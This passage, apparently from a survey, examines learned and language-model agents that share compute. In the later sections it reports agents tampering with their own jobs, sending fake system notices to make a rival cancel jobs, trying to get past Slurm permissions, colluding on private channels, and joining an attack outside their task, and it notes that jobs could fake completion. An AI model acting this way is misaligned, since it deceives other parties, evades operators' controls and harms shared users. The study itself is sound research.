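| 2 | 84 | 88 | 9 |
| 3 | 79 | 88 | 4 |
| 4 | 76 | 92 | 4 |
| 5 | 75 | 100 | 12 |

If B is slow in fewer than one in nine training episodes, putting five jobs on B gives the lowest average delay, but the agents lose 12 units whenever B is slow. Under minimax regret, they put three or four jobs there and never lose more than 4 units, however often B slows down. When B is not slow, they do slightly worse than they could.

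The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately achieves minimax regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied conditions, although they did not always find the minimax policy. Applying them to a data centre would be harder, because calculating regret requires an estimate of the best possible result in each condition, and someone has to put the right conditions into the simulator.

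If the agents could observe B's speed, they wouldn't need a compromise, because they could put five jobs on B when it runs at normal speed and two or three when it is slow. An extra measurement may therefore help more than a more cautious training method.

### Detecting change and falling back on a rule

An operator can also let the learned policy run in familiar conditions and switch to a simpler rule when something looks wrong. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested this idea on video streaming, where a policy chooses the picture quality to suit the network. It compared three warning signals, which measure how unusual the current observations are, how uncertain the expected return is, and how uncertain the choice of action is.

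The first two were promising, but uncertainty about the action did much worse. One possible reason is that a policy can be unsure simply because two actions are equally good, as they are for the tenth agent when nine jobs are on server B.

Unusual conditions aren't always harmful. In RLScale-Bench, bursty and flash traffic were both new to PPO. Switching to the rule would have reduced violations on flash traffic from 19.1 to 15.0 but raised them on bursty traffic from 13.7 to 30.0. A detector that reacted only to novelty would probably have switched to the rule in both cases.

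*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) makes the same objection and proposes monitoring safety directly. Its method, for machines under the control of learned software, combines a predictor that keeps learning with adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin of error around each forecast. A simple version for a service would forecast an upper limit $q_t$ for latency. If $m_t$ is 1 when the latency exceeds the limit and 0 when it does not, the monitor sets

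$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(m_t - \rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the acceptable share of misses and $\eta$ is a step size. Adding up these changes over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t = \rho + \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

As long as latency has a maximum, the limit can't grow forever, so the last term shrinks to zero and the share of misses approaches $\rho$ no matter how the traffic changes. The operator can switch to the rule whenever $q_t$ rises above the service's target.

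This guarantee applies over the long run, and misses tend to cluster just after a change. With $\rho$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 10 milliseconds, each miss raises the limit by 9.5 milliseconds. If latency suddenly jumps to 95 milliseconds above the limit, ten forecasts in a row will be too low before the monitor catches up.

False alarms are another problem. An allocator that acts every 15 seconds makes 5,760 decisions a day, so a 1% false alarm rate would cause about 58 needless switches. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce this number but delay the response to a real problem. If many agents share a detector and a fallback rule, they may also all move to the same server at once, as in the models of oscillating demand.

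The fallback must also suit the new conditions. When B's delays double, sending every job to A is no better than the policy it replaces, since both total 100 units.

### Retraining in use

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) argues that retraining on recent data is not enough to handle lasting changes. A neural network that trains only on new conditions can lose what it learned about old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. An allocator that retrains during a busy week may then have to relearn how to handle a quiet one. Some methods try to prevent this by detecting when conditions change and treating the old and new data separately. The paper reports that the best available detectors failed on the kinds of change found in real systems. Traffic that drifts gradually, for instance, may have no clear moment of change to detect.

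Retraining may also take too long. Mao and colleagues trained Decima for at least 50,000 iterations, each taking between 1.5 and 5 seconds. That adds up to between 21 and 69 hours, too long for a surge that lasts an afternoon. An agent that learns on the live system also has to try actions that may hurt real customers.

Researchers have tried to shorten the process by training a policy that can adapt from a small amount of new experience. *AWARE* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) reports that its autoscaler adapted to new workloads 5.5 times as fast as an existing method that starts from a policy trained elsewhere. A bootstrapping stage, designed to protect the service while a new policy is learning, cut SLO violations during training by a factor of 16.9. This large reduction suggests that unprotected training on a live service does considerable damage.

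When agents share a resource, the reward also limits what retraining can achieve. With B at half speed and five jobs on it, each job takes 10 units, the same as on A. An agent that learns only from its own delay gains nothing by moving, so the system stays at 100 units however long the agents train. With difference rewards, the penalty for using B would be 18 units, and agents would leave until two or three remained.

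### Trials on live systems

Researchers can simulate only the changes they think of, so trials with real users are valuable. *Learning in situ* (2019) describes Puffer, a free website that streams six television channels and is also a randomised trial. Each session gets one of several methods for choosing picture quality or controlling network congestion, and viewers don't know which. Because all the methods run at the same time on real connections, they face the same evening peaks and network faults.

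A trial of this kind is harder to run on a shared cluster, because one group's choices affect the other's delays. Suppose five of the ten agents keep an old policy that puts two of their jobs on B and three on A. The other five get a new policy based only on each agent's own delay, and they all choose B. With seven jobs on B, the new policy's jobs wait 7 units each, and the old policy's jobs wait 8.8 on average. The new policy looks better, but the average over all ten jobs has risen from 7.5 units to 7.9. If every agent adopted the new policy, that average would rise to at least 9.1. To avoid this error, an operator could randomly assign whole clusters to one policy or the other, or switch a single cluster between them at random times.

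There is less published evidence from production systems. Hattay and colleagues mention energy savings of up to 15% at Google as a success for learned cluster management, but the source they cite is about cooling data centres, not scheduling jobs. Qiu's dissertation, drawing on work with IBM, reports that learned models can fail or underperform in production because the assumptions behind them do not hold there.

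## Language-model agents that share computing resources

Most of the allocators described so far learned from a numerical reward. A language model can also choose a server or request memory, by reading a prompt and writing a reply that a program turns into an action. In the experiments below, nobody trained the models to allocate the resource. The models received goals, rules and scores only as text, and their weights stayed fixed.

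A poor result is harder to interpret when it comes from a prompted agent than from a trained allocator. If a trained allocator overloads a server, its designer can examine the reward and the training. A prompted agent may do the same because of its instructions, the rules of the experiment, or tendencies from the model's general training.

### Five agents on a throttled server

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that produce images, text, video, code and speech on one server. The server can supply 20 TFLOPS (trillion calculations a second) in each round, and each agent requests between 2 and 8. If the requests add up to 20 or less, every agent gets what it asked for. If the total $D$ is higher, an agent that requested $x$ gets

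$$x\left(\frac{20}{D}\right)^2.$$

This rule cuts more than it needs to. When all five agents request 8, each gets 2, so the server delivers only half of what it could. If they all requested 4, each would get 4.

The rule also gives no agent a reason to hold back, as the amounts it allocates show.

| Request of each of the other four | The agent gets, if it requests 4 | The agent gets, if it requests 8 |
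|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 5.56 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 3.13 |
| 8 | 1.23 | 2.00 |

Once the total requested passes 20, an agent still gets more by requesting more as long as its request is smaller than the other four combined, which is always the case here. An agent that cares only about its own output should therefore request 8 whatever the others do, and the only Nash equilibrium, in which all five request 8, wastes half the server. One of five agents with equal requests would gain by asking for less only if the rule raised the fraction to a power above 5 instead of squaring it.

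The prompts gave the agents two goals, producing good output and avoiding throttling, and the researchers varied which came first. After each round, the agents received a report on the allocations and the size of the cut. The server lost less compute when the prompt put avoiding throttling first, or left the order open, than when it put the agent's own output first. Throttling continued under all three prompts, and some agents never lowered their requests, apparently relying on the others to do so.

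The prompt that put the agent's own output first called for high requests, so the high requests made under it are weak evidence about the models. The failure under the prompt that put the limit first is more informative, because the agents could have stayed within the limit by requesting 4 each. However, the evidence is limited, because each prompt was tested in only three repetitions of five rounds.

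A quota of 4 TFLOPS per agent would end the throttling because the agents' combined use could not exceed the available capacity, although some of that capacity would sit idle whenever an agent needed less than its share. Huang and colleagues suggest hard limits but did not test one in this experiment.

### A fee in a queue for a processor

Another simulation does include a price. Agents A, B and C queue for one graphics processor, which costs \$30 an hour for the first 20 hours and \$150 an hour after that. Each agent's job has a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Each agent starts with \$180, enough for the first stage at the low price, and earns \$500 for completing that stage. An agent that finishes a stage goes to the back of the queue and may move one other agent to the front.

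When these promotions were free, A and C tended to promote each other, and the processor ran A, C, A, C. Both finished their jobs in exactly 20 hours, and B never started. The agents' written reasons included building an alliance and unsettling a rival at no cost. When each promotion cost \$80, the processor ran A, C, A, because A had nothing to gain by paying to promote C again. Huang and colleagues consider the fee an improvement because fewer runs ended with some agents using the whole low-price period and another unable to finish.

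The fee looks worse when measured by finished jobs. No schedule can finish more than two, because only two jobs fit in the low-price period and no agent can afford a stage at the high price. Two jobs finished when promotions were free, but only A's finished when they cost \$80. In that case, C needed four more hours and four were left, but B was next in line with a six-hour stage that no longer fitted. Without promotions, the three first stages would have taken 18 hours and nobody could have finished. The alliance that shut B out therefore also allowed two jobs to finish.

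### A reserve that can run dry

Processor time is available again the next second, however heavily agents used it, but some other resources recover only if their users hold back. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a shared energy reserve of this kind. They suggest that compute pools and rate-limited services could behave similarly, but they tested only the energy reserve.

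Four copies of the same model each manage an electricity user with a battery and a daytime surplus. After using its own surplus, each agent is 2.75 kWh short every night, or 11 kWh for the group. Each agent can draw on the shared reserve, switch off some demand, or contribute daytime surplus to the reserve instead of storing it. The public grid covers any remaining shortfall. Each agent's prompt contains instructions to keep its own supply running and to limit its use of the grid. It also includes a warning that heavy use of the reserve can reduce later capacity, but no instruction to preserve the reserve.

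The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. With $S$ kWh in it, and leaving wear aside, it gains

$$r\,S\left(1-\frac{S}{60}\right)$$

each day, where $r$ is the refill rate. The gain is highest at 30 kWh and falls to zero when the reserve is empty. The researchers changed only $r$ and measured how far the reserve fell below half of its current capacity. In the table, 0 means it never did so, and 1 would mean it was always empty. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 24 rounds.

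| Highest daily gain (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three kinds of group preserved the reserve when it could replace 11 kWh a day and overdrew it when it could replace less. At the lowest refill rate, the reserve ran almost completely dry in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The agents then had to use the grid, and they drew 93% to 99% of their grid energy in the second half of the run.

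A small saving at the start would have prevented this. At the lowest refill rate, the group needed to save 1.83 kWh a night, or about 0.46 kWh per agent, which is less than 5% of an agent's nightly demand of 10 kWh. When the reserve is empty, each agent is short by the full 2.75 kWh. If nobody had saved, the reserve would have run out in about the tenth round, so the agents seem to have saved a little, but not enough.

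Each agent saw the reserve's current level and expected gain, but not the other agents' demand or past withdrawals, and it could not send messages. To notice that the group was taking too much, it had to guess that the others needed as much as it did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning, poor understanding of how the reserve refills, and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern.

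At the lowest refill rate, a higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no statistically significant difference for GPT or Grok.

### A capacity game with larger models

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, used larger models in the same kind of capacity game that Johnson ran with very small ones. In each round, three or four agents chose whether to try to use a resource with room for one or two of them. As in Johnson's game, an agent won by trying when demand stayed within capacity and by staying out when it didn't. Unlike the small models, these agents knew the capacity and the number of players. They also saw how many agents had tried in the last five to ten rounds.

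When four agents shared a resource with capacity for two, smaller models such as GPT-3.5 overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.5%. If each agent had tried to use the resource at random half the time, demand would have matched capacity on average, and overload would have occurred in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson conclude that the models did worse than chance and that greater capability made overload more common.

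The random benchmark reflects what an operator wants, but the scores in the game reward something else. Suppose all four agents try with the same probability $p$. Trying wins if at most one of the other three tries, and staying out wins only if all three do. An agent has no reason to prefer either choice when

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.65. At this equilibrium, the resource is overloaded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' rate of 53.8% is therefore close to what agents would produce by playing the game sensibly for their own scores.

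The larger models' rate of 72.5% is well above that, but it may not be reliable. An overload involves at least three of the four agents, so the average agent must have contributed to overload in at least 54% of rounds. But the paper also clusters agents by behaviour, and 19 of the 20 agents from its four-player runs with large models are in a cluster whose members contributed to overload in an average of 20.6% of rounds. These figures cannot both be right if they describe the same runs, even if the cluster's other agents never contributed to an overload. Mori and Johnson add that the small and large groups may have differed in their prompts and in how the experiment added randomness.

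The prompts had a large effect. In games with three agents, all using larger models, and room for one, the researchers gave every agent the same personality.

| Behaviour of all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious prompt | 25% |
| Contrarian prompt | 70% |
| Prompt to expect patterns to repeat | 81% |
| Optimistic prompt | 89% |
| Random, trying a third of the time (calculated) | 25.9% |
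| Random, trying half the time (calculated) | 50% |

The cautious prompt matched the better random rule, but it can also leave an agent without the resource for long stretches. Across all the experiments, 58% of agents with this prompt fell into a cluster that tried to use the resource in only about 20% of rounds. For agents in that cluster, the longest wait for the resource averaged 73.5 rounds, which an operator who counted only overloads would miss.

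### Giving up places in a Slurm queue

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, had two agents share two graphics processors through Slurm, a real job scheduler for computing clusters. The first agent already had six 18-minute jobs in the queue, enough to fill both processors until the reservation ended. The second had six 3-minute jobs, none of which could finish unless the first agent gave up a place. Both agents were prompted only to act as the situation called for, and they could message each other.

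The researchers tested five models in both roles, running each of the 25 pairings 20 times. The table shows what share of its six jobs the first agent gave up, on average.

| Model | Share given up when this model held the queue | Share given up for this model when it was waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4% | 27.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | 9.9% |
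| Kimi K3 | 17.5% | 21.2% |

Giving up a larger share of jobs does not always improve the allocation. Cancelling one job frees 18 minutes on a processor, enough to run all six short jobs. The first agent could therefore raise the number of finished jobs from 6 to 11 by giving up one job, or 16.7% of its queue. In one run, Grok offered to cancel four jobs to open a window of about nine minutes, far more cancellations than the other agent needed. The averages also don't show how often agents gave up exactly one job, since some may have given up none and others several.

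Cassel and colleagues work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic makes Claude, one of the models in the comparison. However, they counted the jobs from Slurm's records rather than relying on a model's judgement.

### Tampering, deception and permissions

Some agents tried to get around the queue by tampering with their own jobs, such as by rewriting the jobs' code, or by trying to interfere with the other agent. Cassel and colleagues counted 273 attempts of both kinds, and Gemini made 222 of them. Gemini made at least one attempt in 61% of its runs as the waiting agent and in 18% of its runs as the agent that held the queue. No other model did so in more than 11% of its runs in either role.

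These rates combine tampering with deception, so they do not show how often each model lied. The clearest deceptions were messages disguised as system notices that told the other agent to cancel its jobs. The researchers found ten of these, all sent by Gemini as the waiting agent. The recipients generally recognised where they came from.

Slurm's permissions blocked all 153 attempts to change the other agent's jobs. The 41 attempts to run a job outside Slurm produced nothing, because the jobs needed a graphics processor and data that were available only on the cluster's compute machines. Slurm also blocked ten attempts by Grok and Kimi to help the other agent by raising its jobs' priority.

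The permissions did not stop an agent from changing its own jobs. If a scheduler records only that a job finished, an agent can make the job do less work and still appear to have completed it. Preventing this would require a separate check of the job's output.

The researchers compared job records with their own observations and excluded 46 of the 500 runs. They excluded 18 of the 100 runs in which Gemini held the queue, compared with 5 or 6 each for Claude, GPT and Grok. Because the exclusions were uneven, small differences between models in the table of jobs given up are hard to interpret.

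### Instructions, requests and names

Cassel and colleagues also simulated two versions of the sharing problem. In the first, one agent held all the capacity of a shared machine for testing software. If it gave up two of its six batches of tests, another agent could run all twelve of its own smaller batches. In the second, one agent held a purchasing budget. If it gave up one of its six items, it could pay for all eight items on the other agent's list.

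| Model | Shared test capacity | Shared purchasing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 88% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 3.6% |

The percentages show how often the agent shared. GPT-5.5 almost always shared test capacity and almost never shared the budget, although giving up one purchase helped the other agent more than giving up one batch did. The wording of the prompts is a likely reason. The test agents were told to do what the situation called for, whereas the purchasing agents were told to complete their assigned task and reminded that any money they transferred would no longer be available for their own list. The two versions also differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled test of the wording.

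The effect of communication is also uncertain, because none of these experiments compared the same agents with and without messages. The Slurm results suggest that asking helps. When Grok was the waiting agent, it asked for processor time in only 23% of its runs, compared with 86% to 100% for the other models, and received much less.

A further 320 runs with the purchasing budget gave firmer evidence that names matter. The researchers separately varied which model made the request and which name Claude saw. Claude shared in 55% of runs when it saw its own name and in 21% when it saw GPT-5.5. Which model made the request had no significant effect. On a platform with many customers, an agent that behaved this way could give some of them less because of the model they had chosen. An operator could reduce the risk by hiding model names from agents that allocate resources.

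### Signs outside these experiments

None of these experiments ran on a service with real customers. Slurm is real software, but the researchers chose the jobs and deadlines to create a conflict, and the other resources existed only in simulation.

Cassel and colleagues cite an incident from outside their own tests. In 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which was not part of their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents joined because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others. The incident shows that agents may make sacrifices for one another in ways their operator does not want, although it was not a dispute over computing resources. Cassel and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that groups of Claude agents began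 to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel.

Cassel and colleagues report that commentators disagree about why the agents in the Hugging Face attack helped one another. The proposed explanations are altruism, a kind of advance commitment to cooperate, and habits that multi-agent reinforcement learning had strengthened.

### Training the agents together

Researchers have begun to train language-model agents jointly, for example to write different parts of a radiology report. Because those agents share a task, the main difficulty is dividing credit for the result among them. When agents share a server, the reward also needs to reflect the compute they take from one another.

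Suppose each TFLOPS an agent receives on the 20-TFLOPS server adds 1 point to the quality of its output. If all five agents request 4 and one of them raises its request to 8, its own output rises from 4 points to 5.56, but the total for all five falls from 20 to 16.67. Rewarding each agent only for its own output would therefore reinforce the requests that trigger throttling. With a team reward or a difference reward, the same change would lower the agent's reward by 3.33 points.

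A penalty on requests could also work. If training subtracted between 0.6 and 1 point for each TFLOPS an agent requested, it would be stable for each agent to request 4 TFLOPS. Below 0.6, an agent would gain by asking for more than its share, and above 1, by asking for less. The designer would have to recalculate this range whenever the number of agents or the value of their work changed. The designer might also be able to state the penalty in the prompt, but a prompted agent may not respond to it as a trained one would.

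The discount factor also affects whether agents exhaust a shared resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what would happen if each agent did the best it could for only its own electricity supply. At both of the lower refill rates, the agents drained the reserve with a discount factor of 0.90 but preserved it with a factor of 0.94 or more.

The calculation used simple fixed strategies and an approximate equilibrium, so 0.94 is not a general threshold. The result still suggests that if the designer sets the discount factor too low, joint training could drain a shared resource even when every agent learns its task well.
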